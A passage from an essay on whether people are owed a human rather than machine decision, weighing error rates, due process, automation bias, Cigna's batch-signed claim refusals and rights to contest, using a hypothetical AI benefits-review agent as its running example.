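*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) gives the fullest version of the reply. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looks for a general justification of such a right and concludes that there isn't one. He points out that people take part in every machine decision, since engineers choose the data and the goal. He argues that the right can therefore only mean that a human must act after the machine has classified someone, and he asks why the timing should matter so much.

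Huq thinks the argument from dignity assumes, without evidence, that a human decision-maker respects the claimant more than a machine does. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge her in minutes, discuss her failings in front of others or dislike her. An impersonal system could spare her this, and he suggests that people on welfare, whom others often look down on, might find it less humiliating. He also doubts that people give clearer reasons than algorithms do, since a defendant with no legal training may find the criminal courts just as baffling.

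Huq then takes up the complaint that a machine judges people by statistics. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because the screen looks blue to her. If both are wrong, the owner has been unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, perhaps poor eyesight, because her belief was supposed to depend on what the screen was showing. Some philosophers argue that courts need evidence like the friend's, since people have a reason to obey the law only if the evidence would have been different had they obeyed it. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest and gives the individual no complaint. That seems too quick, because a claimant also has an interest in a decision that would have gone differently if she had been well. But an agent that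 reads her medical records can provide such a decision.

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. An office would have to use a system that met the usual industry standards, did not depend on flawed data, and respected privacy, equality and due process (the American constitutional requirement of fair procedure). He wants people to be able to enforce this right in court.

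The right concerns the system as a whole. If the agent wrongly stops the payment of the woman who was in hospital, Huq would ask whether the system is flawed, which a single mistake would not prove. An article in Psyche describes this right as a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument, rather than a claim to a correct decision. The woman would have a good case if the agent regularly ignored hospital stays, but she would be unlikely to know how it had treated other claimants. Regulators and auditors could enforce such a right much more easily.

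Huq also sets limits on machine decisions that help the defender more than he suggests. He thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little data, where nobody can define what they should predict, and where the decision has an ethical element. He counts welfare decisions among those that suit machines, but deciding whether a woman is "too ill to work" can involve judging how much pain anyone should have to work through, which looks like an ethical question.

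### How noisy human judgement is

The accuracy reply depends on people being worse at deciding than machines. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has long argued that they often are. In *Noise* (2021), he and his co-authors Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony distinguish bias, which pushes judgements in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. For a numerical judgement, the two combine as follows:

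average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose two caseworkers assess people who each need 10 hours of care a week, and one awards 6 hours while the other awards 14. The average is right, so there is no bias, and an office that checked only its averages would miss the problem. But the noise is 4 hours, and every claimant gets the wrong amount.

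Real judges can vary this much. *Noise in judicial decision-making* used a Polish exam for early-career judges that included a 390-minute sentencing task. The exam affected their career prospects, so they had more reason to take care than people in the usual short experiments. The researchers called sentencing "closer to roulette than to justice". According to the University of Cambridge, some judges would drop a theft case or impose a fine worth six Big Macs, while others would impose four months in prison for an identical theft.

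Sunstein argued in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, though they can also perpetuate discrimination already present in their data. A fixed formula does eliminate noise, because it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, but it is less clear that agents built on language models do. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested language models on Chinese court cases, varying details such as the characteristics of the judge. Even at the setting that removes most randomness, the models' outputs were inconsistent more than 15% of the time on average, and 14 of 15 models showed significant unfairness. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, three models that played jurors in sexual assault cases varied less than human jurors and were slower to convict, but they had the same psychological biases.

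The benefits office can measure these faults in an agent by giving it the same file many times with one detail changed. It can't easily do this with a caseworker, who would recognise the file. This is an advantage of machines, provided that somebody runs the tests and corrects the faults.

### Bail in New York

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could beat judges comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. When judges there decided whether to release a defendant before trial, the law required them to predict whether he would come back to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to make the same prediction, then simulated letting it choose whom to release. They estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer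 people without increasing missed dates.

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. An algorithm might rate a man as safe when the judge had jailed him for something he said in court, and no data would show which was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on this problem in *Man and Machine*. They point out that judges can consider facts missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that tiredness and irrelevant impressions can also sway them.

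Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90, so they can have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, it chose better than the strict judge did. This method works well for testing decisions to jail more people. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge had jailed, so estimating that requires further assumptions.

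The gains were also simulated, and real courts have not reproduced them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons of people with algorithms give mixed results, and that advice from such tools has had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of the tools in use are older statistical formulas rather than machine learning. The usual measure of accuracy is how often a tool gives a higher risk rating to a defendant who later does what it is meant to predict than to one who doesn't. In a review of six pretrial tools, this ranged from 64% to 73%, where guessing would achieve 50%. These figures do not show that machines already judge people better in general, although Kleinberg and colleagues give good reason to think that they could in some tasks.

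### What newer comparisons count as correct

A bail decision has a checkable outcome, because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. Many legal decisions have no such outcome, so researchers who compare AI systems with judges have had to choose what to count as the right answer.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and the experimenters varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. If following precedent is correct, GPT-4o did better. But law students had behaved like GPT-4o, and few people would want students to replace experienced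 judges. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner reported a similar result for rules about which state's law applies to a case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the AI models applied the rules without a mistake, while the judges disagreed and sometimes got the law or the facts wrong.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, as did 123 retired judges. The study notes that nobody knows the correct sentence, so it used the judges' average as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to that average.

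This benchmark makes some sense. If three judges give 2, 4 and 6 years and the right sentence is 4, the average is exactly right, although two of the judges are off by 2 years. If the right sentence is 2 years, the average is 2 years too long, and the judges' average error is also 2 years. The error of the average is never larger than the judges' average error, but the average keeps any error that the judges share. If judges punish some kinds of offender too harshly, a model that matches their average will do so too.

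The pilot study *Comparing AI and Human judges* has a similar limitation. It found a strong correlation between models' predictions and the sentences that courts had imposed. A model can at best equal the courts by that measure, so the measure can't show that a model judges better than they do.

Eugene Volokh's test does without a correct answer. He proposed it in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) because lawyers disagree about which rulings are correct, so it asks only whether an AI judge's opinions persuade experts. The experts would not know which opinions were the AI's, and it would pass if it did at least as well as the average human judge. This is fair to the machine, since it asks no more of an AI than people ask of judges. (Tasioulas's complaint, that persuasive reasons may have played no part in the ruling, still applies.)

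*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) came close to applying this test by giving language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% on the knowledge questions, but the examiners rated the models' written judgments poorly, and the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well write better judgments.

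Experts may disagree with one another, which is a harder problem for Volokh's test. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people graded models' legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was measured 0.09, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three AI graders agreed with one another more, at 0.41, but only weakly with the humans. Adding machines to an office's panel would not solve the problem, because they can agree with one another and still all be wrong.

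Medicine usually has a firmer standard. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and counted the published diagnosis as correct. The system found it in up to 85.5% of cases. The 21 doctors in the study averaged 20%, but the comparison was unfair to them because they had to work without colleagues, books or the internet. Still, everybody agreed what the task was. A patient who wants to know which disease she has is owed the right answer, and it would be hard to tell her that a doctor's wrong diagnosis respected her more than an AI system's correct one.

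A benefits review falls between these cases. There is a right answer about whether the woman was in hospital on the day of her assessment, but there may be none about whether her condition is bad enough to excuse her from work, or experts may be unable to agree on it. Anyone citing the agent's 7% error rate therefore needs to explain who decided what counted as an error. If the office compared the agent's decisions with those of senior caseworkers, 7% is how often the agent disagreed with them.

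Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a related objection in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, arguing that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted and that this changes the nature of the decision. An agent might become excellent at predicting who will be back at work within a year, because that outcome is easy to record, even though the legal test is whether someone is able to work. Its measured accuracy would rise, but it would not be answering the legal question.

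When a case could go either way, accuracy is no reason to prefer the machine. Posner says of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", presumably because people can criticise a judge for her choice and others may then choose differently. This helps the defender only in close cases, not in the many where a tired caseworker misses a clear answer.

### Counting the errors in the benefits office

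If the benefits office's figures are sound, having caseworkers decide everything costs 500 extra errors a year. The office could instead have people decide only the cases in which the agent would reduce or stop a payment. Suppose the agent would continue 8,000 payments and refuse 2,000, and that caseworkers decide those 2,000 afresh, without seeing its conclusion. If the agent and the caseworkers each have the same error rate in both groups, the total is:

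8,000 × 7% + 2,000 × 12% = 560 + 240 = 800 errors

This is 400 fewer errors than the caseworkers would make alone and 100 more than the agent would make alone. The result depends on the assumption that the agent's error rate is the same for the cases it continues and those it refuses. If the agent were wrong in 4% of the cases it continued and 19% of those it refused, it would still make 700 errors, but sending the refusals to caseworkers would cut the total to 560. The mixed arrangement produces fewer errors than the agent alone whenever people are more accurate than the agent on the 2,000 cases they take over, whatever the overall rates are.

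The total also doesn't show who suffers from the mistakes. With equal error rates, 140 of the 2,000 people the agent would refuse are entitled to the benefit, and 1,860 are not. Suppose also that a caseworker is wrong 12% of the time about either kind of claimant, even in cases the agent got wrong.

| Who decides | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 910 | 290 | 1,200 |
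| The agent decides everything | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| The agent continues payments, caseworkers decide the rest | 17 | 783 | 800 |

On these assumptions, the mixed arrangement makes 100 more errors than the agent but wrongly refuses 123 fewer people. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a file that misled the agent is likely to be difficult for a person too. Even if caseworkers caught only half of the agent's wrongful refusals, 70 people would still keep an income they were entitled to. The table is also strong evidence against human-only review, which wrongly refuses more people than either alternative.

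Huq is sceptical even of human review limited to refusals. He argues that defenders tend to ignore the cost of reversing a correct refusal, since money paid to someone who isn't entitled to it could have gone to someone in need. This cost is real, but a wrong payment and a wrongful refusal are rarely equally bad. A disabled woman who loses her only income suffers much more than the public does when the office mistakenly pays someone for another year.

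He also worries about who would ask for a review. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. *Psyche* gives the example of well-off parents who contest their children's deservedly low grades. The mixed arrangement avoids this problem because every proposed refusal goes to a caseworker, whether or not the claimant knows how to complain. Finally, he objects that people may add errors when they review a machine's conclusions. Caseworkers who decide afresh are not reviewing the agent's conclusions, though an office might find it hard to keep them from learning what the agent had proposed.

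### What a hearing is worth apart from its result

American courts have already had to decide how much procedure a disability claimant is owed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after corresponding with him and his doctors, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that courts should consider how much the person stands to lose, how far the extra procedure would reduce the risk of error, and what the procedure would cost the government. In simplified form, a hearing is required if:

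reduction in the risk of error × harm of an error > cost of the hearing

If the claimant asks for a caseworker to decide in place of a more accurate agent, her risk of error rises from 7% to 12%. That makes the left-hand side of the test negative, so she would fail it even if caseworkers worked for free.

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in 1976 that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. He and others developed what lawyers call a dignitary theory of due process, which holds that a fair hearing has value whatever its result. Mashaw later wrote that people need to explain and justify what they have done, and that taking away the chance to do so denies their self-worth. Lawrence Solum argued in 2004 that there are reasons for a right to participate beyond its effects on accuracy and cost. Most people would agree that a court wrongs a defendant if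 it convicts him without hearing him, even if he is guilty and nothing he said could have changed the verdict.

Huq tests this theory against existing law. The American constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to a lawyer, and in most trials the lawyer speaks for him. Huq concludes that the law mainly protects a defendant's choice of representative and does not protect participation for its own sake. The example is less damaging to the theory than he thinks, because a defendant who speaks through a lawyer still has his case put to a judge who has to listen. Huq says he may not have a complete answer to a related argument from the legal theorist Trevor Allan, who holds that the state can claim citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part in this way as equals.

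The dignitary theory gives the defender a good reason to reject the *Eldridge* test as a full account of fairness, but it does not by itself show that the listener has to be human. The agent could invite the woman to explain why she missed her assessment, consider what she wrote and change its decision. If that counts as a hearing, she has had one from a decision-maker that makes fewer mistakes. To deny that it counts, the defender has to return to the claim that a machine cannot answer her, so on this point the theory is only as strong as the answerability argument.

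Procedure matters more where nobody can check the result. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that courts often can't tell whether an expert agency reached the right conclusion, so they check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. A claimant whose case has no agreed answer can ask for the same protection, and the AI agent's error rate would not be a reason to refuse it. But this too is an argument for good procedure, which a machine might be able to follow.

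### When the defender should yield

Few defenders think that accuracy never matters. Purves and colleagues, Susienka and Tasioulas all accept that a large enough benefit could justify using the machine, but none of them says how large. The trade-off is easier to see if one asks what a human decision would have to be worth to the claimant. She has reason to insist on a caseworker only if:

value to her of a human decision > (human error rate − machine error rate) × harm of an error

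Caseworkers get 12% of cases wrong and the agent 7%, a gap of 5 percentage points, so to justify keeping the caseworkers, a claimant would have to value a human decision at no less than a twentieth of the harm of a wrong one. Some claimants might reasonably value it that much. A perfect agent would widen the gap only to 12 points, or about an eighth of the harm, so someone who valued a human decision more than that would never have a reason to prefer an agent in this office. If caseworkers got 40% of cases wrong, a perfect agent would open a gap of 40 points, and keeping the decisions with caseworkers would be much harder to defend.

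The harm of an error also grows with the stakes. If wrongly imprisoning someone is ten times as bad as wrongly stopping a benefit, the same gap costs ten times as much. Defenders usually want to reserve the gravest decisions, so they have to hold that the value of a human decision rises at least as fast. This is plausible for a prison sentence, which condemns someone as well as confining him. It is doubtful for a cancer diagnosis, where the patient mostly wants to live. (Arkin makes a similar case for weapons that would kill fewer civilians.)

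A rule for everyone needs a better justification than one person's preference, because the extra errors of human-only review also fall on people who would have preferred the agent. In the benefits office, the defender should give up human-only review at the present gap of 5 points, because the mixed arrangement makes 400 fewer errors and still gives a human decision to everyone the agent would refuse.

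The harder choice is between the mixed arrangement and the agent alone. On the table's assumptions, sending refusals to caseworkers currently causes about two wrong payments for each wrongful refusal it prevents. If the agent's error rate fell to 1% and it still refused 2,000 people, that figure would rise to about 13. A legislature willing to make ten wrong payments to prevent one wrongful refusal should therefore keep the caseworkers until the agent's error rate falls to about 1.3%, nearly 11 points below theirs. Below that rate, preventing wrongful refusals would no longer justify keeping the caseworkers, and the defender would have to show that a human hearing is worth the extra errors for its own sake.

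## The reply that a human signature is not a human judgement

A human hearing can be worth extra errors only if a human really considers the case, and some scholars think this seldom happens. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), a law professor at Oxford, examines the purposes of that right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He finds that people mostly cannot do the oversight required of them. Because the policies are based on the assumption that they can, an agency may adopt a faulty system and point to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

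This reply is in one way more damaging than the reply from accuracy, because it accepts the defenders' aims. A defender who cares little about error rates still wants a person to think about the claimant's case. If the law gives her only a caseworker who clicks "approve", she loses the machine's accuracy without gaining anything.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Nick van Terheyden had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill. The refusal letter, signed by one of Cigna's doctors, said the test was not medically necessary. In 2023 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that the doctor who signed it had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

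Cigna's system, PxDx, starts from a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis. A computer flags any claim that doesn't match the list, and a doctor then signs the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work.

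Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody loses care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than an AI agent, but the case is a good test of human review because many states require an insurer's doctor to review such refusals, and a doctor's name was on the letter. If the refusal had been openly automated, van Terheyden would at least have known that nobody had considered his case.

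When patients sued Cigna in California, state law already allowed only a qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California was not persuaded. The patients' insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and the court held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that an algorithm's decision does not become the director's because he "pushes the button". At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. The court dismissed some of the claims, partly because three of the patients had never gone through PxDx. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026.

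A court can easily see that 1.2 seconds is too short to review a file. It would have more trouble with a doctor who spends four minutes on each file and agrees with the computer 97% of the time, since she might agree because the computer is usually right or because she has stopped checking its answers.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can lead a caseworker to miss something the agent didn't mention, such as a stay in hospital, or to follow the agent despite contrary evidence in front of him. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to announce events, the students using it responded correctly to 59% of them. Students without an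 aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

This can happen even if the caseworker isn't lazy, because he may supervise the agent less well as it becomes more accurate. If it gets 7% of cases wrong, he has to read 100 files to find seven mistakes. If engineers cut the rate to 1%, the same reading turns up only one, and he will probably read less carefully.

Offices often add time pressure. In a University of Michigan article, Green (2025) says reviewers tend to be "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. When a company measures only speed, reviewers have a reason to skip the files even if no one tells them to.

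Reviewers can also take a personal risk by disagreeing with the agent. If a caseworker overrules it and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is his own rather than the system's. The economist Alex Albright studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Her results are consistent with the idea that the recommendation partly shielded judges from blame if a defendant they released went on to offend.

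Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. Both studies measure how far advice moves decisions, but they don't measure attention, since a judge can think hard about a defendant and still give in to fear of the voters.

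### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC explains, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

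The Observer gives the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car as examples. In 2018, the Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that drove itself nearly all the time, a job people do badly.

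Green describes a similar shift of blame in Detroit. Police there arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph. The police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives should have checked, but their duty to check also gave the department a way to defend the software.

Albright's judges seem to be in the opposite position, because some of the blame falls on the algorithm. This may be because judges have more power. A judge can point to the recommendation and keep her job, whereas a driver or a junior caseworker usually has nobody to pass the blame to. This is awkward for the answerability argument. A legislature may require a human so that the claimant has someone to address, but the office may use that person as someone to discipline. He can apologise to the woman who was in hospital, but if he has never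 seen how the agent treats missing records, he can't explain the decision or promise that it won't happen again.

### How well people correct machines

A review requirement could still be worth having if reviewers caught enough mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone and how well they did it together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g).

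The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one task, people identified 81% of bird photographs correctly, an AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and the two together with 69%. People who are worse at a task are also likely to be worse at judging when to overrule the machine. It made no significant difference whether the system explained its answers.

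Vaccaro and colleagues measure performance, mostly accuracy, and most of their experiments used systems older than today's language models. If the pattern holds in the benefits office, caseworkers who check the agent will make fewer mistakes than caseworkers alone but more than the agent alone. That would support the critic who wants the fewest errors, but it would also give a defender who insists on human decisions a good reason to let caseworkers see the agent's assessment.

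In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule a bail algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The economists developed a way to estimate whether the overrides improved accuracy, even though outcomes were missing for jailed defendants. They found that 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. All the judges had information that the algorithm did not use, such as a defendant's mental health, and the successful ones seem to have used it better.

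This is strong evidence that most of these judges would have made fewer mistakes by following the advice. But judges who reject more than half of the recommendations to detain are not rubber-stamping them. They also worked in different conditions from Cigna's doctors. A judge holds public office and has the authority to say no, and nobody expects her to decide 50 cases in 10 seconds. How much a reviewer thinks for herself probably depends a good deal on such conditions.

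In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors who received sound advice, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The trial measures accuracy, and indirectly attention, since a careful reader could have caught the errors. It was small, and it did not compare the misled doctors with doctors who had no advice.

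Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on programmers using Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is encouraging, though interruptions are only a rough measure of attention. But a caseworker loses little if the agent is wrong about a stranger, unlike a programmer whose own project breaks.

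None of these studies measures respect. Nobody can consider a patient in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short shows that respect was absent. A longer review doesn't prove respect, because a caseworker can spend an hour on a file and despise the claimant throughout. Researchers could get closer to measuring respect by asking reviewers afterwards what they remember about the person and what would have changed their minds. Adams-Prassl may be correct that the right to a human decision often fails to protect dignity, but most of the numbers concern accuracy.

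### A right to challenge the decision

Lawyers use "human in the loop" to mean a person who has to act before a machine's output takes effect. In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says having such a person might be "a good start" but often won't work. He would rather have people involved before, after and above the loop. In the benefits office, claimants' groups and staff could help decide in advance what the agent may do. Inspectors could examine its results across all 10,000 reviews and suspend it if they found a pattern of mistakes. The claimant could challenge the decision afterwards.

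Green's proposal concentrates on the first of these stages. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can perform the oversight it plans to rely on. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. These requirements would probably have stopped a system that relied on 1.2-second reviews. They would do less to help the woman who was in hospital, because a system that is sound overall can still be wrong about her.

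A right to contest the decision would give the claimant a remedy of her own. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, point out that American proposals mostly regulate systems in advance, and they argue for adding an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They distinguish possible versions of the right in two ways. It can set precise rules, such as a reply within 14 days, or a looser standard, such as a reply within a reasonable time. It can also guarantee only a procedure, or define what counts as a good objection as well. The second distinction matters to the claimant because a purely procedural right would get her a hearing but still let the reviewer apply a rule under which every missed assessment counts as a refusal to cooperate.

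The US Supreme Court set out much of the procedure for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before a state cut them off. Adapted to the agent, it would run as follows:

1. **Notice.** Before the payment stops, the office tells the woman that it plans to stop it, that an agent reached this conclusion and how she can object.
2. **Reasons.** It tells her which fact and which rule counted against her, here the missed assessment and the rule on refusing to cooperate.
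3. **A hearing.** She replies in person, by telephone or in writing, and sends a letter from the hospital.
4. **A reviewer with power to reverse.** An official who took no part in the original decision reads the file and her reply, decides whether the payment should continue and gives his own reasons.

This official has an easier task than a caseworker who checks the agent's output all day. The claimant has told him where to look, so he doesn't have to guess which of 100 files contains a mistake. He also has a letter that the agent never saw, and new information of this kind is probably why some people can improve on a machine.

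Contestation is a weak safeguard because most people don't contest. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, explained the incentive: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" ProPublica later reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the federal programme for older people) appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 100 refusals, then, patients challenged about 20 and overturned about 16. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 80 refusals were probably more often correct. But if even a tenth of them were wrong, eight patients went without cover they were owed.

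The reviewer's independence matters too. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to another Cigna doctor, who upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden probably could not have documented one without a test. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, who found in his favour seven months after the test. Van Terheyden, himself a physician, thought very few patients would have pushed as hard.

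### Deciding afresh

On Susienka's account, a doctor who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds has not borne the moral weight of any of them. A defender can therefore say that Cigna broke the rule she wants, and that this is no argument against having the rule. She can also say that critics have tested the wrong task. Much of their evidence shows that people are bad at noticing a machine's errors, but judging whether a woman is too ill to work is a different task, and caseworkers did it before the agent was introduced. On this view, the evidence counts against token review and in favour of having a person decide the case afresh.

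This answer is right in principle, but it is of little use if offices always return to token review when money is short. Suppose a proper benefits review takes three hours, including a conversation with the claimant, and a caseworker has 1,500 hours a year for reviews. If the agent would refuse 2,000 of 10,000 claimants, deciding those cases afresh would take 6,000 hours, or four caseworkers. Deciding all 10,000 would take twenty caseworkers, so an office that used to decide every case by hand can afford four.

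At ten minutes a claim, Cigna's 300,000 refusals in two months would take 50,000 hours, full-time work for about 150 doctors. The company would probably not hire them. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a refusal. Proper reviews would have cost more than that, so a rule requiring them would have led Cigna to keep paying for the test. That would have been good for patients, though other customers would have paid for some unnecessary tests.

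Deciding afresh is also hard to arrange. If the office sends caseworkers only the files in which the agent would refuse, they know its conclusion as soon as a file arrives. The office could hide the conclusion by mixing in 2,000 files in which the agent would continue the payment, but this would require four more caseworkers. Mixing in 500 would require only one more, but four out of five files would still be proposed refusals. The agent has usually assembled the file as well, so a caseworker who reads only what it collected starts from the agent's account of the case.

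A caseworker who never sees the agent's conclusion also loses its help, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people generally do better with a machine's help than without it. She could instead decide first and see the conclusion afterwards, which Green discusses as a way to reduce deference. Where she and the agent disagree, she could explain in writing why she is keeping or changing her decision, or a second caseworker could take the case.

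A law that wanted real decisions would need to be much more specific than one that asks for "meaningful" involvement. It would have to require at least the following:

- The caseworker records a decision and her reasons before she sees the agent's.
- She can request records that the agent did not collect, and she hears from the claimant before refusing.
- The office limits how many cases she handles, and does not penalise her for being slow or for disagreeing with the agent.
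- The office regularly slips in test files with known errors, and publishes how many its caseworkers catch.
- Each letter states truthfully whether a person or an agent made the decision.

The test files matter most, because they let a regulator check whether caseworkers are paying attention without relying on the office's word. They would expose a system like Cigna's within a week, though they can't show that a caseworker cares about the people in the files, and no rule could make her care. An office that can't meet these conditions for 2,000 cases should meet them for 500 and tell the other claimants that an agent decided. Putting a caseworker's name on a decision she never made doesn't give claimants a human judgement, and it misleads them about who decided.

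## What people judged by machines say they lose, and whether they may waive it

The wish for a real human judgement may be rare among claimants or nearly universal. Researchers can study this, but so far they have mostly asked people about an imaginary person's case, so their results show how people expect a machine decision to feel more than how it feels to receive one.

### What people object to

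Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). Each participant read 15 invented cases in which a computer had made a decision about someone, such as refusing a loan or freezing a bank account, and thought aloud about whether this was fair. The title comes from a participant who complained that a system had ignored a man's actual ability. Another said there was "no sense of negotiation".

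Some participants accepted predictions based on a person's own past but not on other people's. One agreed with refusing a loan to a man with existing debts, because he had already shown he couldn't repay them. Others doubted that a computer could be fair or unfair, since it just does what people tell it.

In two online experiments, with 325 and 65 people, Binns and colleagues compared ways of explaining a computer's decision. People who saw several kinds of explanation together thought the process less fair when they were shown a similar past customer than when they were told what would have changed the result. The difference largely disappeared when each person saw only one kind. The experiments included no decisions made by humans, so they can't show that people would have felt better treated by a human.

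These online experiments did not measure whether people felt respected. Psychologists have standard questions for this, but in early tests people found some of them, such as whether they could express their feelings, hard to apply to a computer.

### Error, a hearing or a human

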